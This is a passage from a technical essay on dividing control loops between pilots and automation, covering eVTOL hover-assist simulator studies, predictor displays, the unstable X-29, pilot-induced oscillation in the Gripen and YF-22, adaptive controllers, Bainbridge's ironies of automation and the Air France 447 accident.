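A more recent paper, *Piloted Simulation Evaluation of Augmented Control Modes and Mode Reversions* (Horn, Lee and colleagues, 2024), compared attitude control with velocity control. The simulated aircraft was a five-passenger eVTOL, an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, in a 15-knot crosswind. The stick set the aircraft's attitude in one mode and its speed over the ground in the other, which also held the aircraft's position when the pilot let go. A test pilot rated both modes on ten-point scales where 1 is best. Handling scored 3 in both, and workload improved only from 4 with attitude control to 3 with velocity control. But the pilot moved the controls much less in the velocity mode and was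 effectively out of the loop by the end of the task.

These are one person's ratings, but the small difference fits the calculation above, because holding the attitude automatically had already removed the hardest part. The attitude mode was rated well only when the pilot first reset the stick's neutral point to lean the aircraft into the wind. When the pilot had to hold the stick against its spring, both ratings worsened to 5. This seemingly minor detail of the stick mattered more than automating another loop.

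### Stopping at the right place

Getting into a hover is harder than staying in one, because the pilot has to lose all the aircraft's speed just as it arrives. Lombaerts, Shish and colleagues (2025), in *Simulator Evaluations of Assistive Hover Automation Concepts*, had 11 experienced pilots do this in NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator, a cockpit that moves inside a tower 120 feet high. The aircraft was an eVTOL with separate rotors for lift and a propeller for cruising. Below 10 knots it always held the velocity that the pilot commanded, but there were three ways of slowing down to that speed:

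- **Manual deceleration:** the pilot slowed the aircraft by hand.
- **Automatic deceleration:** the aircraft lost 2.5 knots per second and straightened itself out of the angle it had held against the wind. A map showed where it would come to a hover, and this point could drift with the wind.
- **Automatic stop:** the aircraft slowed in the same way but aimed for a target fixed to the ground, which the pilot could move with the sticks.

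Apart from a few outliers, the automatic stop kept overshoots of the landing area within 10 feet in every combination of wind and approach angle. With automatic deceleration, overshoots stayed within 20 feet. With manual deceleration, they exceeded 20 feet in some conditions, especially with a tailwind on the ordinary 6-degree approach. Pilots who stopped accurately by hand usually needed more time, which suggests that they slowed down early and crept in. With the automatic stop, every pilot landed within 30 seconds of starting to hover, but in a significant share of the manual runs they took longer.

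Lombaerts and colleagues acknowledge that eleven pilots were too few for a full statistical analysis. The pattern is still persuasive, because the improvements appeared mainly in the tasks that had been automated. Pilots used the throttle and the twist of the stick less, which were the controls for the automated deceleration and straightening. Their other stick movements showed no clear trend, and altitude errors during the descent hardly changed, because the automation didn't help with altitude.

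Automation also couldn't make up for a poor choice in an outer loop. On steep 12-degree approaches with a tailwind, when pilots came out of cloud at 250 feet, at least half of them exceeded the comfort limit for deceleration with each version, because they had too little time to slow down gently. To avoid this, someone has to choose another approach or decide to slow down earlier, well before the hover.

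A new division of labour can also make flying harder for someone with old habits. In a separate approach task, Horn and colleagues tested a system that let the pilot command flight path and speed independently. Without it, the pilot rated the handling 5. With the left-hand lever controlling flight path and the stick controlling speed, the pilot rated an early version 4 and an improved one 3. With the two controls swapped, the pilot rated the early version 5 on one run and 7 on another, and sometimes confused the controls. The pilot thought past flying experience might explain the preference. *Taming the Tilt* (2026), which proposes a single control scheme for all phases of eVTOL flight, reports initial feedback that non-experts may get used to it faster than trained pilots. Ratings from test pilots may therefore understate how much such a scheme can help beginners.

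### A display that looks ahead

Hovering unaided is difficult largely because the pilot has to anticipate, and a display can help with that without moving any controls. Gunnar Johannsen and T. Govindaraj studied this in a paper for NASA's *Fourteenth Annual Conference on Manual Control* (1978). They used the equations of an aircraft hovering in gusts to calculate how accurately a person could fly it with each of 13 sets of displayed information.

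Their predictor displays extended the aircraft's present motion into the future. One added a bar to the artificial horizon to show the pitch angle 0.7 seconds ahead. The other drew the path that the aircraft would follow over the next 2 seconds. Each future position came from a short sum:

predicted position = x + T·v + ½·T²·a

Here x, v and a are the current position, velocity and acceleration, and T is the time ahead. When T is 2 seconds, the weights on x, v and a are 1, 2 and 2. A pilot who keeps the end of the drawn path over the target therefore responds to speed and acceleration without having to estimate either.

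This sum adds about 63 degrees of phase lead to a slow correction at 0.5 rad/s. With attitude held, the two remaining integrations cause 180 degrees of lag, and a pilot with a 0.3-second delay adds about 9 more. Responding to the present position alone would make the aircraft swing back and forth, but a pilot who simply responded to the end of the path would have a phase margin of about 54 degrees. The display supplies anticipation that the pilot wouldn't need if an automatic loop controlled velocity. It only extends what the aircraft is already doing, so it can't predict the next gust or the pilot's next movement.

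Johannsen and Govindaraj used the optimal control model to predict the pilot's behaviour. The model assumes that a trained person performs as well as human limits allow. The simulated pilot receives every displayed quantity 0.15 seconds late and with some random error. The model estimates the most likely present state from these observations and a description of how the aircraft moves. It then calculates the control movements that give the lowest total penalty for position error, fast pitching and abrupt control. A lag of 0.1 seconds and more noise represent the muscles.

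In the model, halving the attention a pilot gives a display doubles the noise in what they read from it. Johannsen and Govindaraj could therefore calculate the best division of attention and the error that remained. *Prediction and analysis of human performance in a VTOL hover task* had already compared the model's predictions for hovering with measurements from an independent experiment, so Johannsen and Govindaraj were applying an existing method to a new kind of display.

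The ordinary display gave the model position, speed, pitch angle and pitch rate. Removing speed and pitch rate increased the typical position error by about 80 percent. Adding the pitch predictor to the ordinary display cut the error by about 20 percent, and adding the end of the predicted path cut it by about 45 percent. Once the model had that end point, the pitch predictor, those two rates and the rest of the path made almost no difference.

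The predictor worked best in the slow outer loop, even though the fast inner loop is the best one to automate first. Both follow from the same chain of integrations. Automation should start with the fast loop because a person has too little time to respond there, while a predictor helps with the slow loop because so many integrations come before it that its future behavior is hard to judge by eye. Johannsen and Govindaraj suggest that people may find speed over the ground harder to perceive than the rate of pitching because it changes more slowly.

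In the model, most attention also went to movement. Without a predictor, the best division of attention usually gave a quantity's rate of change about 8 to 10 times as much as its value. With both predictors, the position predictor got two to three times as much as the pitch predictor. These ratios are less certain than the predicted errors, because quite different divisions of attention led to nearly the same performance.

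In *Optimal Control Model Predictions of System Performance and Attention Allocation*, Johannsen and Govindaraj (1980) then tested selected displays on people and recorded their errors and eye movements. The model predicted the differences between displays well, but it needed revised inputs to match the sizes of the errors more closely. It therefore seems better suited to choosing between displays than to forecasting how accurately a particular pilot will hover.

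### Can a display replace a loop?

A flight director goes further than a predictor. It combines the errors in position, speed and attitude into one cue, which the pilot keeps centred by moving the controls. The computer does the work of the outer loops, and the pilot acts much like an actuator. The errors can be combined so that the cue responds to the stick like a single integration. The pilot can still ignore the cue, but has to keep watching it, and the human delay stays in the loop.

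Such guidance can work even for beginners. In *Piloted Simulation Assessment of Minimum-Energy Transition Control Strategies* (2025), people followed a displayed target command while flying an aircraft between hover and forward flight. Across groups that included untrained users, 92 percent of the results met the desired standard. But tracking slowly changing targets for a long time on the way back to hover affected both workload and handling ratings.

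The Vertical Motion Simulator study comes close to a direct comparison between a display and an automatic loop. With automatic deceleration, pilots could see on the map where the aircraft would stop and correct the stopping point themselves, while the automatic stop made that correction for them. The automatic stop gave smaller overshoots and needed almost no throttle near the end, even though every version included a flight director. Automating the position loop therefore helped even pilots who already had a prediction and guidance.

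A display can replace much of the anticipation that an automatic loop would provide, but the pilot still has to watch it and work the controls continuously. For a short task flown by an attentive pilot, this may matter little, and it keeps the pilot in practice. Automation doesn't necessarily reduce the amount the pilot has to watch either. Lombaerts and colleagues observed that the more automated versions needed extra information on the cockpit displays, which made a busy pilot more likely to lose track of other things, such as nearby traffic.

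### When the velocity loop drops out

Nothing fails in the hover experiments of Hess and McNally, in Johannsen and Govindaraj's display study or in the Vertical Motion Simulator approaches. These experiments can therefore show what each automatic loop adds while it works, but not whether the pilot could manage without it at short notice. In all of them, it is an advantage if the pilot rarely has to move the stick.

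Horn and colleagues included one such failure. Just over 20 seconds into the hover task, the simulator operator switched the aircraft from velocity control to attitude control without telling the pilot. The stick position that had commanded a steady speed now commanded a steady tilt, so the aircraft accelerated. The pilot noticed, recovered and met every desired standard except the time taken to settle. But the handling rating worsened from 3 to 5, and the aircraft had some tendency to oscillate as the pilot corrected it.

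This failure was mild because the attitude loop kept working, so the pilot had to deal with two integrations instead of four. The same pilot also flew the attitude mode elsewhere in the study, and the aircraft was healthy. *Vertical Motion Simulator Handling Qualities Testing of a Piloted eVTOL Vehicle* (2025) examines a different problem, with four test pilots attempting precise manoeuvres with a low battery or overheated motors. A weak motor can limit how strongly a pilot or an automatic controller can correct an error. If the attitude loop fails as well, the pilot has to close the fastest loop by hand, which someone who has flown only with velocity held may never have practised.

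## Fly-by-wire aircraft: taking the fastest loop from the pilot

With enough practice, a helicopter pilot can close the attitude loop by hand, but some aircraft are too unstable for any pilot to do this. The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings that began flight tests in December 1984, was so unstable in pitch that computers had to steady it throughout the flight. The pilot's stick sent electrical signals to these computers, which moved the control surfaces, an arrangement called fly-by-wire.

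The X-29's designers accepted its instability to reduce drag. A conventional aircraft gets its stability by balancing the lift on the wing with a downward load on the tail, which adds drag (NASA, 2021). The X-29 instead had canards, small movable wings ahead of the main ones, which caused most of the instability and also helped to control it.

Engineers describe this kind of stability by the static margin, which is how far the centre of gravity lies ahead of the point where extra lift acts, as a percentage of the wing's average front-to-back width. If the margin is negative, the air pushes a rising nose up further. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) gives the X-29A a margin of nearly −40 percent, compared with −5 and −8 percent for two earlier unstable aircraft, and likens it to "a reversed weather vane".

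Without the X-29's control system, any deviation would have doubled in about 140 milliseconds in the aircraft's worst flight condition. *X-29A Aircraft Structural Loads Flight Testing* (Sims, McCrosson and colleagues, 1989) gives the same figure for flight at low altitude near the speed of sound. The figure is a prediction, because the control system never failed completely in flight.

### Growth rate times delay

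A simple equation shows why a pilot couldn't do this job. Suppose that a deviation x grows at a rate proportional to its size, and that a controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation it measured T seconds ago:

rate of change of x = a · x(now) − k · x(T seconds ago)

Here a is the growth rate and k is the gain. Without any correction, x doubles every 0.693/a seconds.

The gain has to be greater than a, or the correction is too weak to stop the growth. But the delay also sets an upper limit, above which the swings grow. At that limit, the machine swings steadily at a frequency ω that satisfies

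tan(ωT) = ω / a

and the gain is a / cos(ωT). As ω rises from zero, the left side starts out along the straight line ωT and then curves upwards. It can meet the line ω/a only if that line is steeper at the start, which requires 1/a to be greater than T. A stable gain therefore exists only if a × T is less than 1. In other words, the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

For the X-29, a doubling time of 0.14 seconds gives a growth rate of 4.95 per second, so the delay has to be less than about 0.2 seconds. The table shows the range of gains that different delays allow.

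| Delay (seconds) | Growth rate × delay | Highest stable gain ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| 0.14 | 0.69 | 1.7 |
| 0.18 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 0.30 | 1.49 | No stable gain |

A pilot with a 0.3-second delay fails whatever they do. A pilot with a 0.2-second delay passes in principle, but only by keeping the gain within a range of about 1.5 percent. To illustrate how the X-29's predictions could be wrong, Gera considers a 25 percent error in the effectiveness of its control surfaces. Even a pilot with a 0.18-second delay, the average for people in simple tracking, couldn't absorb an error that large.

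The limit applies to a controller that responds only to the size of the deviation. A controller that also predicts how the deviation will develop can, in theory, exceed the limit. But during a 0.3-second delay the deviation grows 4.4-fold, and so does any error in the controller's estimate of the initial deviation. The real aircraft is also harder to control than the equation implies, because its control surfaces take time to move and its nose takes time to respond.

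### The worst instability a person can hold

In the 1960s, Henry Jex and colleagues turned this limit into a test, the critical tracking task, which Allen and Jex describe in *Visual-Motor Response of Crewmen During a Simulated 90-Day Space Mission*. A person uses a stiff stick to try to hold a line at the centre of a screen, and the further the line is from the centre, the faster it moves away. The person's own tremor and unsteadiness disturb the line, so the experimenters don't have to. A computer steadily raises the growth rate until the person loses control of the line. The growth rate at that point is the person's score, and it is roughly the inverse of their delay, as the equation predicts.

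Allen and Jex gave the test to four young men who spent 90 days sealed in a space station simulator, after training them in about 30 one-hour sessions. They measured the men's delays separately, in ordinary tracking. The scores correlated with the inverse delays at 0.86, and the fitted line implies that the men lost control when growth rate times delay reached about 0.66. Falling short of 1 is to be expected, because at 0.66 the highest stable gain is only 1.8 times the lowest, and a person's gain is never perfectly steady.

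The scores on the simple version and a harder one ranged from roughly 3 to 8 rad/s, comparable to those of professional pilots. The X-29's 4.95 rad/s is within this range, so a practised person with nothing else to do might briefly control a simple machine that unstable. But the score marks the point where control fails, and the aircraft is probably more like the harder version, which puts an integration between the unstable element and the line on the screen. People score lower on that version because, as in acceleration control, they have to respond to how fast the line is moving.

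People can manage only much lower growth rates for longer periods. For steady tracking over about two minutes, Allen and Jex chose 2 rad/s in the simple version and 1.25 rad/s in the harder one, doubling times of 0.35 and 0.55 seconds. The X-29's growth rate is two and a half to four times these rates.

Researchers still use the task, now mostly to study movement and attention. Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, had people balance a cursor for six seconds with sideways hand movements. They defined the critical value as the growth rate at which a person succeeded half the time. As the task became harder, people's hands followed the cursor with a shorter lag. Measuring someone's delay in an easy task may therefore underestimate what they can do in a harder one, although everyone still reached a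 limit.

That limit also differs from person to person. MacKay-Brandt, Garcia-Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *cpCST*, tested 166 adults aged 18 to 76 and found that the maximum instability they could control fell with age. Participants rarely lost control when they then worked for ten minutes at 30 percent of their own limits. If a designer applied the same 30 percent to a pilot with a score of 6 rad/s, the aircraft's deviations would have to take at least about 0.4 seconds to double. This extrapolates from a cursor to an aircraft, but it suggests how far below the critical score a dependable design would have to stay.

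### What was left for the X-29's pilot

The X-29's computers updated their commands 40 times a second. In the worst flight condition, a deviation grows by about 13 percent in the 25 milliseconds between updates, compared with almost 170 percent during a 0.2-second human delay. Sensors, calculations and actuators (the hydraulic devices that move the control surfaces) add to the 25 milliseconds, but the total can still be well below the limit.

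Taking the pilot out of this loop also removed a backup. There was no point in adding a mode in which the pilot flew the bare airframe, so every backup had to be another machine. The aircraft carried three digital computers, each with an analogue one in reserve. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on. The analogue mode had its own sensors and was a simplified way to "get home", as Sims and colleagues put it, and it wasn't designed for aggressive manoeuvres.

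The automation itself had nested loops. A fast loop stabilised the nose, while a slower one adjusted the canards, the wing flaps and the flaps at the rear of the body to reduce drag. Sims and colleagues explain that the designers kept the second loop slow so that it wouldn't interfere with the first.

The pilot worked outside the stabilising loop and used the stick to command how fast the nose should rise or fall. Gera reports that the aircraft was well damped and that pilots found it easy to handle in the landing pattern. When engineers fitted a simple model to its response, they found an equivalent delay of more than 0.2 seconds between the stick and the aircraft. This was too long for the best grade of the military standard, yet no pilot had commented on a delay, even in close formation. Part of this delay may come from the mechanism that gives the stick its feel, and Gera considers it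 an open question whether that part should be counted. If the pilot had been stabilising the airframe, a delay of that size would have used up the whole limit before the pilot reacted.

Pilots also helped engineers check the automated loop. They moved the stick back and forth at frequencies that rose gradually from 0.5 to 30 rad/s, and the engineers calculated the stability margins from the recorded signals. The measured phase agreed with predictions to within about 3 degrees. If flight data differed unexpectedly from a prediction, the team stopped extending the range of speeds and altitudes tested until they understood why.

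Pilots had one complaint, which was about landing. If they raised the nose slightly too early, the aircraft floated above the runway and they had to push the stick forward repeatedly to get it down. Gera attributes this to the type of control system, which holds the nose at its present angle whenever the pilot isn't commanding a change. Pilots no longer had to stabilise the aircraft themselves, but the inner loop that did it for them changed how they had to land.

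### How a slow actuator turns a correction into an oscillation

A more dangerous effect is pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections keep the aircraft swinging. It often starts when the pilot needs precision, for example just above the runway. The nose is a little high, so the pilot pushes the stick forward. The aircraft responds late, so the pilot sees no change and pushes harder. When the nose does come down, it moves too fast, and the pilot pulls back. Once the total lag reaches half a cycle, the swing sustains itself. The same corrections would have worked in an aircraft that responded sooner, although the name implies that the pilot is at fault.

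Engineers can prevent this in normal flight by keeping the lag small. But the lag can suddenly increase when the pilot makes large movements, because actuators have a maximum speed. If a surface swings 20 degrees to either side at 5 rad/s, its greatest speed is 20 × 5 = 100 degrees per second. The X-29's canards could just keep up, since they could move at up to 105 degrees per second, but the flaps at the rear of its body could not, since they reached only 27 degrees per second.

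An actuator limited to 50 degrees per second can move the surface at only half the rate the swing requires. The surface follows the command at its maximum rate but falls behind. When the command turns back, the surface is still moving outward, and it reverses only when the two meet. Its motion therefore traces a zigzag with straight sides that peaks later than the command and doesn't reach as far.

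| Commanded swing, each way | Speed required | Swing achieved, each way | Added lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 50°/s | 10° | None |
| 20° | 100°/s | 16° | 38° |
| 30° | 150°/s | 16° | 58° |
| 40° | 200°/s | 16° | 67° |

At 5 rad/s the surface has 0.63 seconds to travel from one extreme to the other, so it can't swing more than about 16 degrees each way. Doubling the command from 20 to 40 degrees produces no more movement and adds 29 degrees of phase lag. A loop designed with the usual phase margin of 45 degrees has most of its margin left at a 10-degree command and none at 40. The aircraft then seems to the pilot to have stopped responding, so the pilot is likely to push even harder.

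In an unstable aircraft, the stabilising loop uses the same control surfaces as the pilot. When the pilot's commands use all of an actuator's speed, none is left for the computer's corrections. The surfaces then move less than the computer commands, which reduces the stabilising loop's gain, possibly below the minimum needed to stop a disturbance from growing. They also move late, which lowers the highest gain the loop can tolerate. Large, rapid stick movements can therefore disable the inner loop even though the pilot has no part in it.

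### The YF-22 and the Gripen

This happened twice to the Saab Gripen, a Swedish fighter that is unstable in pitch and, like the X-29, depends on its computers. In February 1989 the first prototype began to swing as it came in to land on its sixth flight, and it crashed on the runway. Investigators blamed the flight control system, and Saab revised the software. In August 1993 a production Gripen went out of control at low altitude during a display over Stockholm. The pilot ejected, and the aircraft crashed on an island in the city without killing anyone.

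The Swedish accident investigators concluded that the controls had saturated because the pilot made large, rapid stick movements and the control system strongly amplified them. They also found that the manufacturer and its customer had known such movements could cause a growing oscillation, but had considered it too unlikely to matter, so nobody had warned the pilots.

The YF-22, a prototype of the F-22, crashed at Edwards Air Force Base in April 1992. The pilot had made a low approach and was climbing away when the nose began to pitch up and down. After several swings the aircraft hit the runway with its wheels up and slid to a stop. The pilot survived. The Air Force attributed the crash to a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the control surfaces reached their rate limits. The oscillation began just after the pilot raised the landing gear, which changed how the aircraft responded to the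 stick. The pilot therefore had to adapt to the new response when the aircraft was seconds from the ground, and people in tracking experiments are slow to make such adjustments.

Nobody could have flown the Gripen without its inner loop, so its crashes don't justify handing that loop back to the pilot. The mistake was to treat a pilot's most violent control movements as too rare to design for. Pilots make such movements mostly when something is already going wrong, which is also when they most need the aircraft to respond normally.

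Faster actuators are the most direct remedy, but they are heavier and need more hydraulic power. Designers can also make the aircraft respond less strongly to large, rapid stick movements, which makes it somewhat less agile, or limit the pilot's commands before they reach the actuators so that the stabilising loop always has some actuator speed in reserve. This last option gives the computer's correction priority over the pilot's command for a fraction of a second, because without that correction the pilot would soon lose all control.

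After the Stockholm crash, Saab's engineers adopted a subtler method called phase compensation. An ordinary rate-limited surface continues in the old direction until it catches up with the command. With compensation, the surface reverses as soon as the command does, even if it hasn't reached the commanded position. In the example above, the surface would still swing only 16 degrees each way, but most of the 67 degrees of lag would disappear. The aircraft then responds weakly but on time, which a pilot can handle much better than a late response. Compensation can't restore the lost gain, so a sufficiently unstable aircraft still needs fast actuators.

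Testing has to cover these movements too. The X-29 team required one simulator session before each flight to include exaggerated stick inputs, like those a pilot might make in an emergency, while engineers varied the simulated aerodynamics. Gentle inputs reveal very little about rate limits, because the limits have no effect until the actuator reaches its top speed.

### An inner loop that adapts

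A fixed inner loop relies on its designers' estimate of how the aircraft responds. If damage halves the effect of a control surface, the loop gain halves too and may no longer be high enough. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains in flight to compensate. In model reference adaptive control, a common type, the computer simulates an ideal aircraft receiving the same commands as the real one. It uses the difference between their responses to correct its gains until the real aircraft behaves like the ideal one.

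Engineers can prove that this difference stays within bounds. Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues show in *Stability Analysis of Human–Adaptive Controller Interactions* that the bound alone doesn't make it safe for a pilot to treat the aircraft as the ideal one, because the pilot's commands depend on what the aircraft is doing. If the pilot and the ideal aircraft form an unstable loop, the commands grow, the ideal aircraft swings increasingly widely, and the real aircraft follows it.

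Their model of the human is a standard one:

command = kp · (τz·s + 1) / (τp·s + 1) · e^(−τs) × (target − pitch angle)

In their example the gain kp is 5, the time constants τz and τp are 1 and 5 seconds, and the delay τ is 0.5 seconds. This simulated pilot multiplies slow errors by about 5 and fast ones by about 1, and always acts half a second late. The combined system is stable if every solution s of the following equation has a negative real part, which means that every possible motion dies away:

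det(sI − A₀ − A_τ·e^(−τs)) = 0

The matrix A₀ describes how the ideal aircraft and the human each behave and how the human's commands drive the aircraft. A_τ describes the delayed path from the aircraft back to the human. Because of the delay, the equation has infinitely many solutions, but a computer can find the ones that matter. The condition doesn't depend on how fast the controller learns or on the unknown properties of the real aircraft, so a designer can check it before the first flight but can't fix a bad result by making the controller adapt faster.

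For the numerical example, Yucelen and colleagues used a pitch-control task and a standard method of tuning the inner loop, which balances accuracy against control effort. Raising the price of effort makes the inner loop gentler. The inner loop was stable by itself at every setting, but adding the human changed the picture:

| Human delay (seconds) | Result as the inner loop becomes gentler |
|---|---|
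| Below 0.386 | Stable throughout |
| 0.386 to 0.551 | Stable, then unstable, then stable again |
| Above 0.551 | Unstable, then stable |

Most human delays in tracking experiments fall in the first row, though the 0.4 to 0.5 seconds that some sources give for acceleration control don't. A pilot who is tired or dividing their attention could also move into the second row. An engineer who tested only a vigorous and a gentle setting in that row would find both stable and might wrongly conclude that everything in between was safe.

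Other choices mattered as much. At a delay of 0.5 seconds, the system was stable at every penalty on effort if the designer kept the weight on accumulated command error below about 1.5 in the units of the example. An unstable band appeared between about 1.5 and 4.2. Designers raise this weight to make an aircraft follow commands more exactly, and the change looks like an improvement in any test of the inner loop alone. Raising the weight on the pitch angle itself had the opposite effect and, above about 1.7, removed the instability.

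The third row of the table seems to contradict the usual advice to make the inner loop as fast as possible. This is probably because the modelled human's gain never drops below 1, however fast the error changes, so the crossover frequency depends largely on the speed of the inner loop. A faster inner loop raises it, and a long delay then causes too much lag. A real pilot might notice the swing and use smaller movements. The pilots of the YF-22 and the Gripen didn't do so in time, so a fixed-gain model may fairly describe a pilot in trouble even if it underrates the same pilot in normal conditions.

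Later work made the simulated human more realistic. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) describes a pilot who adjusts to an uncertain machine so that the two together keep following the crossover model. In experiments, the simulated pilot's responses were similar to those of human operators. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) adds a reaction delay to such a pilot and pairs it with an aircraft whose controller is also adapting. This is harder because each is adjusting to a machine that the other is changing. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems with Inner and Outer Feedback Control Loops* (Arabi, Yucelen and colleagues, 2019) adds an automatic guidance loop between the human and the adaptive inner loop, so the human's commands pass through two layers of automation. *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* (2020)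 applies a similar analysis to a flexible drone, where the human's loop again has to be checked separately.

Yucelen, Yildiz and Sipahi (2020) also propose a design check based on this analysis in their patent, *Validating and computing stability limits of human-in-the-loop adaptive control systems*. The designer connects a model of the operator to the adaptive controller, calculates the stability limit for an operating parameter, and approves the controller only if the expected conditions stay within that limit. This check is a sensible minimum because it makes the designer state how slow a pilot the aircraft can tolerate. But its stability condition assumes that the control surfaces can move as fast as the controller commands. An aircraft could satisfy that condition for every plausible pilot and still start to oscillate, as the Gripen did, when a large stick movement drives an actuator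 to its rate limit.

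## Air France 447 and automatic ground-collision avoidance: takeovers in both directions

The Gripen's computers run its fastest control loop for the whole flight, but in many machines, control of a loop passes between person and computer during operation. An airliner's autopilot hands control to the pilots when it can no longer fly reliably. On some fighters, a computer takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. Both takeovers happen when something has already gone wrong. The fighter's computer has been calculating its response all along, while the airline pilots may have had almost nothing to do for hours.

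### Why people make poor backups

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case against relying on a human takeover in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She described designers who consider people unreliable, automate as much as they can, and leave the rest to operators. In practice, the operators have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, which is supervisory control without the easy parts. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

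Manual skill suffers first when operators only monitor. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of gain and timing. Gain and timing determine whether a loop is stable, so operators who have only watched for months may make the process swing when they take over. They then have to wait for the result of each action instead of acting ahead, and can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

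Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. They also need to know its current state. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once has no time to do this. She also mentioned a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have.

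Her argument about monitoring rests on experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. The system therefore needs automatic alarms, and someone has to notice if the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person also can't check a computer's decisions as they happen if the computer makes them faster and weighs more factors than a person can.

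Finally, a process that needs a takeover is probably behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill and less work than usual, but has less skill and more work. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. She saw this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, but it also gave the operators practice.

The last step almost follows from the definition of a takeover. The others are empirical, and Bainbridge supported them with other people's studies, many from process control. Skills could easily fade at a different rate, or in a different order, in an aircraft. The argument also assumes that a person must take over, which Bainbridge didn't accept in every case.

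### Remedies for different amounts of time

Bainbridge argued that the response to a failure should depend on how much time there is. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can safely run for several more minutes, operators can work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand. With less time, they need well-practised, nearly automatic responses, and the machine has to do whatever they don't have time for. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed". If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

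She suggested that operators preserve their skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or by practising on a simulator if that was impractical. A primitive simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, trainers should teach general strategies and let people practise solving problems. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

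A good controller corrects for a developing fault, which hides the fault until the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automation to monitor for unusual corrections and to fail obviously. She also wanted alarms that check other alarms, though she warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse people.

One result she cited complicates the advice to keep people's hands on the controls. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions. But they planned more deeply when the emergency was in the aircraft itself, perhaps because they didn't have to fly at the same time. So if the autopilot disconnects in an emergency, the pilots have less time to think.

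### Four minutes over the Atlantic

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct the flight's last minutes in its 2012 final report. The captain had just gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. The one flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and the other had 6,547.

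The aircraft measured its airspeed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that compare the pressure of the oncoming air with that of the surrounding air. Ice crystals blocked the probes, and the measured speeds suddenly fell and differed from one another. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected. The table gives the time after the disconnection.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The flying pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up; the stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
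| 11 s | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds; the flying pilot is moving the stick from side to side, nearly to its stops |
| 31 s | The speed on the left-hand display becomes valid again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the flying pilot applies full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| 97 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
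| About 130 s | The flying pilot pushes the nose down; the stall warning, which had stopped, sounds again |
| 263 s | The recordings end as the aircraft reaches the sea |

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The airflow separates from the wing, which loses much of its lift. Lowering the nose reduces the angle and lets the aircraft gain speed. At cruising height, the margin before a stall is small. Air France 447's angle of attack was about 6 degrees when the continuous stall warning started, and it exceeded 40 degrees less than a minute later.

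The climb caused the stall by using up speed. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, at up to 7,000 feet per minute. At Mach 0.8, or about 240 metres per second, climbing 3,000 feet reduces speed by roughly 40 metres per second even with no extra drag. The steeper angle added drag, and for the first 18 seconds the engines produced less thrust than level flight needed. The displayed speed fell by a third, from about 275 to 185 knots.

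The BEA's investigators wrote that the correction had to be more purposeful with every passing second. They thought that by two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The pilots therefore had much less usable time than the four minutes and 23 seconds between the disconnection and impact.

### Which loops came back to the pilots

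The failure also changed the aircraft's control law, the set of rules by which its computers turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. "Normal law" includes protections that prevent a stall. Without reliable airspeeds, the computers switched to a version of "alternate law" without them. Different loops ended up in different hands:

| Loop | Before the failure | After it |
|---|---|---|
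| Pitch, the fast inner loop | Computers | Computers, with a slightly different response |
| Roll | Computers | Pilot, with the stick moving the surfaces directly |
| Altitude and heading | Autopilot | Pilot |
| Speed | Automatic throttle | Pilot |
| Limit on the angle of attack | Computers | Pilot, with a warning |

In pitch, the computers still stabilised the aircraft, and the BEA found that it would have stayed practically level without pilot input. Roll was harder to control, because the pilot had to counter every disturbance by hand in turbulence. The BEA found that his corrections were so large that they kept the aircraft rolling, much as Bainbridge had predicted for an operator out of practice. The aircraft stalled because he was also pulling the nose up, not because of the roll. The BEA suggested that he may have had trouble adjusting to two axes that now needed different handling.

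The bandwidth argument explains very little of this accident. Nobody had to close a loop as fast as the X-29's, and 46 seconds passed before the continuous stall warning, more than the 15 to 30 seconds Smith allowed for a person to adapt to a loop. The pilots failed in a slower loop, the one that trades height against speed, because they didn't understand what the aircraft was doing.

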